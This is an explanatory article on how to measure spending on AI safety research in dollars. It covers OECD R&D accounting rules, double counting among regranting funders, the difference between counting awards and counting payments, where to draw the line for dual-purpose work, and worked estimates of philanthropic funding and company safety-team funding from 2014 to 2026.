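# Measuring AI safety research spending in dollars, and what distorts the figures

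## What a dollar figure for AI safety research counts

AI safety research is research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Charitable foundations, governments and AI companies fund it, and universities, nonprofits and the companies' own staff carry it out. Estimates of its size are usually given in dollars a year, often beside a much larger figure for capabilities spending. Capabilities spending is the money that goes into making AI systems more powerful, excluding the cost of serving customers or making the systems safe. The largest capabilities budgets belong to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. Two careful estimates of safety spending for the same year can differ several-fold because they cover different organisations or include different work.

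Underneath any such total is one identity:

**spending = researchers × fully loaded cost per researcher + compute + other costs**

The unit for researchers is the full-time equivalent (FTE), meaning one person working full time for a year, or several part-timers who add up to that. An FTE count can be far from a headcount, because someone who starts on 1 December adds one to the year-end headcount but only about a twelfth of an FTE to the year. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early tally, put Google DeepMind's technical safety group at three to four FTEs at the end of 2016, but most of those researchers had only just arrived.

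Fully loaded cost is everything an employer spends to keep one researcher at work: pay, equity, taxes, benefits, office and support. Company accounts record the equity as stock-based compensation, which is pay in shares or options, and value it under rules that can give a different figure from what the employee ends up receiving. On a university grant, much of the office and support appears as indirect costs, or overhead. These are shared costs, such as buildings and administration, that the university charges as a percentage of the grant's direct costs. Research compute is counted separately and covers computing power for research and model development, but not for serving customers. Other costs cover everything else, such as workshops and prize money.

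An estimate should count each cost only once, but double counting is easy when using figures from other sources. AI Impacts, for example, assumed roughly $300,000 per industry researcher, including overhead and compute. Adding a separate compute line to that figure would count compute twice.

If compute and other costs are zero, $10 million buys 50 researcher-years at $200,000 each, or 10 at $1 million each. If $4 million goes to compute, the remaining $6 million buys 30 or 6. The number of effective researchers is spending on researchers divided by the fully loaded cost of one researcher of a stated kind. The kind must be stated because the same spending gives a different number depending on which researcher's cost is used.

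### Who pays and who does the work

Statistical offices have long had the same problem with research and development (R&D) in general. The *Frascati Manual 2015*, their common rulebook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes two ways of measuring spending. In performer-based reporting, the organisation that does the research reports what it spent on in-house research during the year and where the money came from. In funder-based reporting, the organisation that pays reports what it has paid, or committed to pay, for research done elsewhere.

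The OECD's *Frascati Manual* (2015) strongly recommends collecting figures from the organizations that perform the research, because they know whether the money went on research, how much of it did, and in which year. Its chapter "Government budget allocations for R&D" instead uses funders' budgets, because they are available sooner and because the funder can link the money to a purpose, which the performer often can't. For AI safety, published grant databases also make it easier to start with funders' figures.

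Adding grants to research spending can count the same money more than once. Suppose a foundation grants $10 million to a regranting fund, which passes funders' money on to those who do the work. The fund keeps $500,000 for its own running costs and grants $9.5 million to a nonprofit laboratory. The laboratory spends $6 million on research this year and saves the other $3.5 million. Even if all three report their figures accurately, adding the $10 million, $9.5 million and $6 million gives $25.5 million, when this year's research cost $6 million. Under the OECD rules, the fund leaves the money it passes on out of its own R&D totals, and the cost of raising and distributing grants doesn't count as research.

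The OECD gives the example of a government laboratory with a budget of 10 million, of which 3 million is contract research for outside clients. Its OECD budget entry should be 7 million, because the clients' budgets already contain the 3 million. Adding the gross budget to the clients' payments would give 13 million for 10 million of activity.

Double counting happens in AI safety as well. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that channels donations to projects, warns that some money may appear in more than one row of its tables. For instance, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) donates to BlueDot, and another fund, AISTOF, makes grants through Manifund itself. Funders' figures can also overlap with those of the organisations they support. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI announced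 over $30 million of commitments for 2025 and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. A total that includes those funders' grants already includes much of that money.

Money committed in one year may pay for research in later years. An award-basis count records a whole grant in the year it is announced, while a payment-basis count records the money in the year it is paid out or used for the work. A five-year grant of $10 million would appear as $10 million in the first year and nothing in the next four on an award basis, but as perhaps $2 million a year on a payment basis. AI Impacts tried to count money at the time of the work. For grants that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded in 2015, it assumed no spending in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later, partly because money takes months to get through a university's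 administration. These percentages are assumptions from aggregate data and will be wrong for individual grants, but an award-basis count would have put all the money in 2015, when, on the same assumptions, nobody did any of the work.

Some announced money never becomes a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* says that its funder may not finalise every recommendation. The footnotes to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* show that its figures mix grants already made, a half-year figure doubled to estimate the full year, and sums that funders only plan to give. That mixture is reasonable in a guide to who has money, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much research took place.

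Funder and performer totals will differ even when both are measured accurately. If a company pays a contractor $1 million for a safety evaluation that costs the contractor $800,000, the funder's figure includes $200,000 of profit and the performer's does not. An in-kind contribution, which is a gift of compute, model access or staff time, creates a similar gap because the giver may report it at list price while the recipient, having received no money, reports nothing. Spending on data centres and chips is capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets. The OECD records the full price in the year of purchase and ignores depreciation, while company accounts might spread $30 million of chips over three years at $10 million a year. Adding the purchase price to the depreciation counts the chips twice, for a total of $60 million. The OECD advises publishing any gaps between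 funder and performer totals along with their causes, and notes that a gap need not mean that either side measured badly.

A funder count also misses some spending. The largest omission is what companies pay their own safety staff, because it involves no grant. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety organisations in China have almost no money, while technical safety research there continues to grow. A list of philanthropic grants would therefore show almost no safety research in China.

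### Where to draw the line

The other big choice is scope. The narrowest common version includes only research on catastrophic risk, such as work on AI systems that deceive their overseers or escape human control. A wider one covers all technical safety work, including ordinary reliability. Still wider versions add governance research, training programmes for new researchers, and product safeguards such as filters that stop a commercial chatbot from answering dangerous requests. The amounts below are invented. They are in millions of dollars for one year, with capabilities spending fixed at $4,000 million.

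| Work included | Added | Running total | Capabilities dollars per safety dollar |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research on catastrophic risk | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Other technical safety work | 60 | 160 | 25 |
| Governance research | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Training programmes | 30 | 230 | 17 |
| Product safeguards | 170 | 400 | 10 |

Any row in the table can be a defensible answer if it is reported with its label. But people don't always use these labels consistently. For example, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, used "AI safety money" to mean election spending, which doesn't fit any of the rows.

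AI Impacts included organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence and left out people who did verification, auditing or transparency research for other reasons. The practical case for counting by stated aim is strong, because it is hard to identify and price the relevant parts of mainstream computer science. But the total could then include one laboratory and leave out another that does nearly identical work.

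The difficulty is greatest for dual-purpose work, which makes a system both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a way to convey goals that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots follow instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for them. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, leans more towards safety. Researchers usually pursue it to detect dangerous reasoning or hidden goals, but a better understanding of a model can also help engineers improve it.

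Suppose that companies in the invented world spend $100 million on RLHF and $40 million on interpretability, and that both amounts are included in the $4,000 million for capabilities but in none of the safety rows. The total for all technical safety work is then $160 million. Adding interpretability raises it to $200 million, adding RLHF instead raises it to $260 million, and adding both raises it to $300 million. Each dollar added to safety should also be subtracted from capabilities, so counting both as safety lowers the ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending from 25 to 1 to about 13 to 1 ($3,860 million against $300 million), without any additional research.

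One way to settle such cases is to classify projects by purpose. The OECD gives the example of a project to develop fuel cells for military use in remote places. The content is energy research, but the OECD would file it under defence because a defence ministry funds it with defence as the primary objective. By this rule, a company's use of RLHF to make a chatbot more pleasant would not count as safety research, but an experiment on whether human feedback can still control a model that is better than its human raters would. This seems preferable to including or excluding a whole technique. However, it requires project-level records, and many tallies are less detailed. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, assigned each of 89 recommended organisations to one or two cause areas after a brief look at the organisation's website.

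Counting AI safety spending by purpose requires trusting what people say their purpose is. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", but it also intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) gives the company's total reported funding as $8 billion. If all of that counted as safety spending, this one company would far exceed most grant-based totals. The $8 billion is also money raised over more than two years, not annual spending.

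Splitting mixed projects by percentage avoids having to count all or none of their budgets as safety research. If 30% of the RLHF budget is safety research, the safety total rises by $30 million. The percentage is a judgement, so the estimator has to publish it, and a company that classifies its own mixed work, as Anthropic does, has to publish its rule. Dual-purpose work also matters for decisions about compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules tested, committing compute to safety before knowing how well the safety technology works had little downside, except where safety work also advanced capability.

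### Which questions dollars can answer

Dollars are the right unit for measuring what society should give up to make AI safer. Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* uses a framework by the economist Chad Jones, who is on leave from Stanford and working at Anthropic, to work out how much society should pay to make an AI catastrophe less likely, much as car buyers pay for airbags. Its answer is a lot more than society pays now.

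Judging how neglected AI safety is requires knowing how much research is being done, and spending is only a rough measure of that. If ten researchers leave $200,000 posts at nonprofits for $1 million posts at companies, spending rises from $2 million to $10 million, but the number of researchers stays the same. AI Impacts suspected that something like this had inflated the growth it measured for 2016. In its model, a researcher who moved from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI became roughly ten times as expensive. AI Impacts also acknowledged that the same person might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind, so a count of researchers is a rough measure too.

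The ratio of capabilities spending to safety spending is adequate evidence of what companies and donors choose to pay for, but it can be badly misleading as evidence of whether safety research is keeping up. Suppose $10 million of safety money employs people at $200,000 each, and $100 million of capabilities money employs people at $1 million each. Capabilities then has ten times the money but only twice the researchers, 100 compared with 50.

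A grantmaker deciding where the next dollar goes needs an even narrower estimate, of the research it would buy at a particular organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund bases its allocations on estimates of the marginal utility of granting to each applicant. A field total gives some idea of how crowded the obvious projects are, but it doesn't show whether an applicant has a good candidate waiting for an offer or has been failing to hire for a year. In the second case, the next dollar buys no research until someone accepts the job.

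## Adding up grants and public budgets

Most estimates of philanthropic and public spending on AI safety start from lists of grants. To turn those lists into a yearly total, an estimator has to:

1. List the funders, including foundations, pooled funds, advisers who direct other people's giving, and government bodies.
2. Extract each grant with its recipient, amount, date and length, and note the day of the download.
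3. Apply the scope rule to each grant, or to a stated share of it.
4. Remove regranting, so that money passing through two funders counts once.
5. Assign the money to years, on an award basis or a payment basis.
6. Add public budgets, minus whatever companies and private donors paid into them.

Scope has to come before regranting, because a fund that passes money on may spend only part of it on AI safety.

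Extracting the grants is difficult because funders' databases lag behind their giving and old entries can change. On 1 November 2026, Manifund noted three large grants that Coefficient Giving had announced but not yet added to its public database. They were $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they come to at least $240 million, about as much as the database's 2026 total for Coefficient's main AI fund. The 2025 total for another Coefficient fund dropped from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

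Manifund's staff have combined many of these lists into one database, Trace. It listed $2.8 billion of AI safety funding when *Announcing Trace* (2026) introduced it, and $3.5 billion by November. The increase probably mixes new grants with newly found older ones, so it can't be used as a growth rate for funding. Manifund also cautions that AI software assigned most of the cause labels, and that some fund totals are guesses because the funders don't report. For one fund, AISTOF, Trace has itemised grants for only 9% of an estimated $47 million. Anyone using the database for a yearly total should first remove the guesses to see how much is left, then check the labels on the biggest grants by hand. A few large grants make up much of the money, so a fairly short check can cover much of the total.

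### Counts from 2014 to 2026

The earliest series, from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good, was republished by AI Impacts. It adds up the budgets of organisations working on AI safety. This was manageable for 2014, when almost all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had an AI safety programme, and the author used the mix of projects at those with only a partial focus on AI safety to estimate how much of their budgets to count.

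Later counts mostly switched to funders' databases. Stephen McAleese, a software engineer, analysed the databases of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and several other funds for *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which he updated with 2024 data in January 2025. He included research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out work on fairness, privacy and jobs. For 2023, he counted about $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a smaller fund that mostly supported individuals and new projects. His 2024 total was a little over $100 million, according to *Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times column reprinted by DT Next. He thought his main chart probably underestimated funding because it left out academic grants, smaller funds and companies'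 own teams.

McAleese also collected two estimates from the years in between. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's database to estimate spending by effective altruism donors in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range for 2020 in his book *The Precipice*. The most recent figures below are sums of the rows in Manifund's funder bulletin as of 1 November 2026.

| Year | $ million | Estimate and method |
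|---|---:|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | AI Impacts, organisations' budgets |
| 2015 | 3.3 | Same |
| 2016 | 6.6 | Same |
| 2017 | 10.5 | Same, forecast |
| 2019 | about 40 | 80,000 Hours, grant database |
| 2020 | 10–50 | Ord, range |
| 2024 | just over 100 | McAleese, grant databases |
| 2025 | 566 | Manifund, funders' totals |
| 2026 | 1,852 | Same, expected |

These figures come from more than one series, and a change of method can outweigh several years of growth. In 2017, for example, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Coefficient's main donors, put $30 million into OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Forbes India. A count of grants that labelled all of it AI safety would come to almost three times the forecast for the entire field. The budget-based series, by contrast, had OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, or at most $450,000 a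 year at its assumed $300,000 per researcher.

### How much of the jump from 2024 to 2025 is growth

The sum of Manifund's 2025 rows is more than five times McAleese's 2024 total. Coefficient supplied most of the 2025 money, and its own figures depend heavily on what it includes.

| Coefficient Giving, $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 |
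| Public grant list, main AI fund | – | 324 |
| Public grant lists, main AI fund and GCR Opportunities Fund | – | 409 |

The top two rows come from Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) and *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), respectively. Fieldbuilding means training programmes, events and other ways of bringing people into the field. Coefficient's giving grew 3.4-fold or 2.1-fold, depending on which of the top two rows one uses. Comparing the $46 million with the $409 million would instead give ninefold growth.

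Manifund uses the $409 million figure, which leaves out grants that Coefficient hasn't published. There must be some, because Coefficient's own figure of $351 million is larger than the public total for its whole main AI fund. The $409 million also includes everything from the GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund, though that category covers more than AI. The first error lowers the total and the second raises it, but they may not cancel out.

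Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025. That was more than twice what it directed in 2024, so the 2024 total can't have been much above $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $5–6 million a year through 2024.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Coefficient Giving (own figures) | 168 | 351 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 30 | 60 |
| SFF | 41 | 35 |
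| LTFF | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| Total | 245 | 447 |

These four grew about 1.8-fold. The gap between $100 million and $566 million then splits into three parts:

- $145 million separates McAleese's 2024 total from the $245 million that these funders report for the same year. This is all scope and source. He drew a narrower line, and he was working from whatever the funders had published by January 2025.
- $202 million is growth at the four funders.
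- $119 million is money in Manifund's 2025 column that has no 2024 counterpart here. Of this, $58 million is the difference between $409 million and $351 million for Coefficient, and $61 million comes from four further funders.

Growth therefore explains at least 43% of the gap in dollars, or about 55% if the last $119 million grew at the same rate as the rest. Growth explains less of the gap when it is expressed as a ratio, because spending rose about 1.8-fold and differences in scope and source account for the remaining factor of three.

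This estimate is rough because SFF's figures include some grants outside AI safety and Longview's 2024 figure is an upper limit. But only a large error in Coefficient's numbers would bring the growth close to fivefold.

### What the 2026 figure rests on

The $1.85 billion for 2026 is a much weaker number than the 2025 total, because it consists mostly of plans.

| Funder | 2026, $ million | Basis |
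|---|---:|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 200 | Target from hiring materials, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | 100 | Target, with over $60 million raised by August |
| SFF | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 45 | Forecast for its first grant round |
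| AISTOF | 40 | Private communications (Trace estimates $25 million) |
| Five smaller funders | 53 | Mixed |

Only the figures for SFF, BlueDot and Manifund itself, which total $83 million, are based on grants recommended or recorded during the year, and Manifund scaled up two of them to cover the remaining months. Coefficient's forecast has substantial support, since it committed $352 million in August alone. It also expects its total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding to exceed $1 billion without counting biosecurity, so its figure doesn't obviously need to be reduced to remove out-of-scope funding.

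The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", as part of a plan to invest over $1 billion across several programmes in the following year. AI resilience covers biological and cyber defences and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models. Manifund's $250 million figure for the foundation is an estimate of how much of the larger plan will go to AI resilience. By November the foundation still hadn't published a list of grantees for the programme.

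The foundation has also paid out much less than it has approved. Manifund cites reporting by Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, or about 27%. At that rate, $250 million in awards would mean $67 million in payments. Until the foundation names its grantees, $130 million, marked as unverified, seems a safer figure to enter for awards, though even that is too high for a count of safety research alone.

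The Longview row shows how much an extrapolated figure can change. Earlier in 2026 it was $350 million. A figure on Longview's website had risen from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June, and doubling that increase gives $354 million. Doubling assumes that the second half of the year will match the first, which is risky when one donor's decision can change the total by tens of millions. By November the row was $200 million, a target that no longer appears on Longview's website. The $150 million drop is more than any funder except Coefficient gave in 2025.

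The table lists the GTR AI Safety Fund at about $10 million for 2026 because its founder committed €50 million over three to seven years, or €7–17 million a year. But he launched the fund in mid-September, so the 2026 figure shouldn't include a full year's money.

Funders have given both more and less than they planned. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months in 2025, with more available for good applications. Coefficient's technical safety giving for the year reached $157 million, partly because of that call. In March 2026 its chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September it was on course for almost three times the 2025 level. SFF expected to recommend $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. By contrast, the Navigation Fund once announced $20 million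 a year for AI safety, which seems never to have materialised. The FTX Future Fund made many grants before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November 2022, and recipients had to return many of the later ones. McAleese's count of about $32 million in grants from the fund stops at 1 August.

Gifts to a funder measure research spending even less directly. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million in 2021, which McAleese left out of his chart. The institute's listed grants for 2025 total $7.08 million. Counting the gift when it arrived would have made 2021 by far the largest year on record until 2026, even though the gift paid for hardly any research that year.

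### Assigning grants to years

Timing changes the figures even when every grant is real and in scope. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Counted by award date, the grant adds $11 million to the 2021 total, or $2.2 million to each year's total if spread evenly. McAleese used award dates and cited this grant to explain why Open Philanthropy's total fluctuates from year to year.

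In the 2014–2017 series, the author tried instead to count money in the year the work was done, so CHAI's entry for 2022 would have been what it spent that year. This method is better if the organisation's accounts are available. People who have only the funder's list can spread a grant evenly over its years, but the yearly figures will be wrong if the group takes time to hire, as the author expected of new centres, including CHAI. For example, if an $11 million grant is spent as $1.0, $1.6, $2.4, $3.0 and $3.0 million over five years, the first year's spending is less than half of the even share of $2.2 million.

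Recent grants are larger, so the correction is too.

| Grant | Award, $ million | Years | Per year if spread evenly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CHAI, 2021 | 11 | 5 | 2.2 |
| BlueDot, 2025 | 25.6 | 3 | 8.5 |
| FAR.AI, 2025 | 28.7 | 3 | 9.6 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 68 | 3 | 22.7 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | 70 | 2 | 35 |

The FAR.AI grant probably accounts for most of the $30 million in commitments that the organisation announced for 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a copy of the grant record, dates the grant to September 2025. If FAR.AI spent it evenly from the start of that month, only about $3.2 million would have been spent in 2025.

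For a whole field, an award-basis total overstates current research when giving is rising and understates it when giving falls. Suppose that every Coefficient grant in its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding portfolio lasted two years, with half the money spent in the year of the award and half in the next. Awards of $168 million, $351 million and $1,000 million for 2024 to 2026 would then pay for:

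- 2025: 168/2 + 351/2 = about $260 million, against $351 million awarded
- 2026: 351/2 + 1,000/2 = about $676 million, against $1,000 million awarded

Coefficient doesn't publish the average length of its grants in this portfolio, so the two-year length is an assumption. Even one-year grants need correction if they come late in the year. If the $352 million from August 2026 were spread evenly over the twelve months from September, $117 million would fall in 2026 and $235 million in 2027.

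The award basis is still the right choice for some purposes. A new organisation that wants to know how readily funders are approving grants can learn more from awards than from payments, which reflect decisions made a year or two earlier.

### Removing money that appears twice

In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million. The LTFF made $6.67 million in grants that year, of which McAleese put $4.3 million down to AI safety. Suppose that Open Philanthropy's $46 million for the year includes the gift. There are then three possible totals for the pair:

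- Adding both figures gives 46 + 4.3 = $50.3 million and counts some money twice.
- Removing the gift from Open Philanthropy's side gives 46 − 3.1 + 4.3 = $47.2 million.
- Keeping the gift, and counting only the part of the LTFF's safety grants that other donors paid for, gives 46 + 2.3 = $48.3 million.

The last two figures differ by $1.1 million because the LTFF spent about a third of its money outside AI safety. Counting Open Philanthropy's gift to the LTFF would include that third as safety spending. It is better to leave out the gift and count the LTFF's own grants, as McAleese did, because their purpose is easier to see. But if the original database never labelled the gift as AI safety, subtracting $3.1 million would make the total too low.

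Manifund's 2026 rows contain several overlaps of this kind. The LTFF closed in August 2026, and about $2 million of its remaining money appears both in the row for its successor and in the row for Lightcone Commons, where several funders make decisions together. AISTOF made $2.8 million of its grants through Manifund. Some or all of BlueDot's $11 million may have come from Coefficient. The largest possible overlap involves Moskovitz, who is funding $29 million of SFF's main 2026 round and about $5 million of Lightcone's first round. The funders' publications don't make clear whether Coefficient's $1 billion includes any of that money. If all these overlaps are real, they total roughly $50 million, or under 3% of the total. Manifund's view that repeated money barely affects the overall picture looks right. The problem is far worse for small funds, since other funders may supply half their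 money or more.

### Adding public money

Public schemes often include private money. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making advanced AI systems act as their developers intend. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had over £27 million available in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

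An estimator could easily count that £5.6 million twice, once as OpenAI's safety spending and again as part of the £27 million fund entered as UK public spending. The total would then be £32.6 million instead of the correct £27 million. In a table with separate lines for companies and governments, the £5.6 million belongs under companies and less than £21.4 million belongs under governments, because Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also back the fund. No breakdown of their contributions has been published. Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF also have their own rows in Manifund's bulletin, so parts of the fund could appear under companies, philanthropy and government at once.

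The department described the £27 million as money available to the fund and announced a second round for the summer, so some of it may be for projects that the institute hadn't yet chosen. Dividing it by 60 to get £450,000 per project would therefore also be a mistake.

Other funding also mixes money from different types of sources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an AI Safety Fund of over $10 million, which its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes as a joint effort by AI developers and philanthropic partners. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese's figure of $11 million for academic research in 2023 combines $10 million from this programme with about $1 million from other sources. If Open Philanthropy's money was spread evenly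 over the two years, $2.5 million of the $11 million was philanthropic, and a total that already includes Open Philanthropy's grants should add only the remaining $8.5 million.

Government institutes need a further adjustment, because their budgets also pay for work such as testing companies' models, writing standards and advising ministers. An invented institute with a budget of $80 million might pass on $20 million in research grants, $5 million of which came from companies, and spend the other $60 million on its own work. If timesheets show that half of that work is research, the public research figure is $15 million in publicly funded grants plus $30 million in-house, or $45 million, which is 56% of the budget. If another quarter of the institute's own work is model testing and the scope rule counts testing as research, the figure rises to $60 million.

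Launch announcements are a poor substitute for annual accounts. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. This was start-up money for a new body, so counting it as one year's research spending would get both the period and the purpose wrong. US programmes may not have a total yet. AI Forge, a joint scheme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers universities about $1.5 million each over one year. Proposal summaries are due on 6 November 2026, so the scheme will add close to zero to research spending in 2026, however many awards it makes.

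### A philanthropic total for 2025

Applying the corrections to 2025 gives several totals, all in millions of dollars.

| Step | Total |
|---|---:|
| Sum of Manifund's rows | 566 |
| Add the Future of Life Institute's grants (+7) and remove AISTOF's grants through Manifund (−2) | 571 |
| Replace Coefficient's $409 million with its own figure of $351 million | 513 |
| Spread Coefficient's awards over two years | 422 |

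$513 million is the better estimate of what philanthropic funders committed, and $422 million is closer to what their money paid for during the year. Both totals include training and some policy work but exclude public budgets and companies' spending on their own safety staff. Counting only technical research means replacing Coefficient's $351 million with its $157 million, which lowers the award-basis total from $513 million to $319 million. That is still too high, because it includes all of the other funders' training and policy grants.

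## Estimating what frontier AI companies spend on safety

The philanthropic totals leave out what frontier AI companies spend on safety research done with their own staff and chips. This spending is hard to estimate because company accounts rarely separate safety from other research.

In October 2026 Anthropic published a prospectus for selling shares to the public. It reportedly gives no figure for safety research, but estimators can use other numbers in it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, cites its headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, and Gan uses the prospectus to work out how Anthropic divides its compute spending. According to a passage Gan quotes, Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". This may explain the missing safety figure, since Anthropic may not have a safety budget for compute to disclose.

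Some of the largest figures in the prospectus don't help estimate safety spending. Anthropic recorded a net loss of more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and other financing instruments, and paid for no research. Anthropic has also signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, or $45–64 billion a year on average. Counting the whole sum in 2026 would repeat the award-basis problem on a far larger scale. In 2025, Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity.

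Anthropic also states that it has delayed releases and limited early access to some models so that safety measures could keep up. The revenue it gave up is a cost of safety, possibly a large one. But that money didn't pay for researchers or chips, so it doesn't belong in a total of research spending.

Safety spending is harder to estimate at the other companies. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams and xAI all belong to larger groups, where safety research would be a small part of a much bigger research budget. For OpenAI, Gan cites outside estimates that research and development took about three quarters of its compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Those estimates cover all research, so they give only an upper limit on safety compute.

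### Team size times cost per person

McAleese, whose count of grants gave the 2024 total, also estimated what four companies spent on their own safety teams. He multiplied the size of each team by the typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover costs such as taxes, benefits, offices and compute. The doubling is a rule of thumb based partly on the tax returns of two nonprofits.

| Company | Employees | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Total, $ million a year |
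|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | 1.6–15 |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | 2.9–20 |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | 6.2–32 |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | 1.2–5.5 |

His total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. He calculated it in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that accepts a range for each input and repeatedly draws random values from it. The total can also be checked by hand. The middles of the team ranges are 12.5, 12.5, 25 and 10 people, and multiplying these by each team's cost per person gives $5 million, $7.5 million, $15 million and $3 million, or $30.5 million altogether.

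Adding the four companies' low ends and high ends gives a range of about $12 million to $73 million. Guesstimate's range for the total is narrower because it treats the errors as independent, in which case all four companies will rarely be at the same extreme at once. That assumption is doubtful here. An analyst who defines "safety team" too narrowly at one company will probably do the same at the other three, making all four estimates too low. A range closer to $12–73 million would have reflected the uncertainty more fairly.

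The $32 million is McAleese's estimate of what it would cost to fund these teams if they were nonprofits such as Redwood Research. That is a sensible way to compare contributions, but it isn't an estimate of what the companies spent. He expected the figure to be too low because companies such as OpenAI spend much more on compute than nonprofits do.

The model is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still useful for seeing which inputs matter. Each row below starts from the $30.5 million and makes one change. The team of 250 is an invented number.

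| Change | Total, $ million a year |
|---|---:|
| None | 30.5 |
| Apply the doubling consistently to Anthropic's $360,000 salary | 33.5 |
| Remove Conjecture | 27.5 |
| Triple the salaries instead of doubling them | about 46 |
| Double every salary | 61 |
| Put 250 people on Anthropic's safety team instead of 25 | 165.5 |

Team size is the input most likely to be wrong by a factor of ten. The model uses a headcount of 164 for Anthropic, which had about 5,300 employees by September 2026, or 32 times as many. If the safety team had stayed at 25 people, the model's estimate of its spending would still be $15 million. If the team had kept the same share of the workforce, it would have about 810 people and cost $485 million. Neither is likely. The team has probably grown, but its share of the workforce has probably fallen, because a company that grows this fast hires many people for sales, customer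 support and infrastructure, and total headcount doesn't show how far the share has fallen.

Even a published list of safety staff would need adjusting. Suppose a company has 100 people on its safety team who spend 30% of their time on product safeguards, and 200 engineers elsewhere who spend 10% of theirs on safety research. If the estimate excludes product safeguards, the company has 70 + 20 = 90 FTEs of safety research. Counting only the safety team would give 100, and counting everyone with a safety project would give 300.

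The salaries are out of date too, and they leave out most of the stock-based compensation that frontier companies pay, which can be worth more than the salary for senior researchers. The list of companies includes Conjecture, a small London start-up that doesn't train the most capable general models, but omits Meta and xAI, which try to. The multiplier is the most serious problem, because a safety researcher at a frontier company may now use compute worth several times their pay.

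### From a share of compute to dollars

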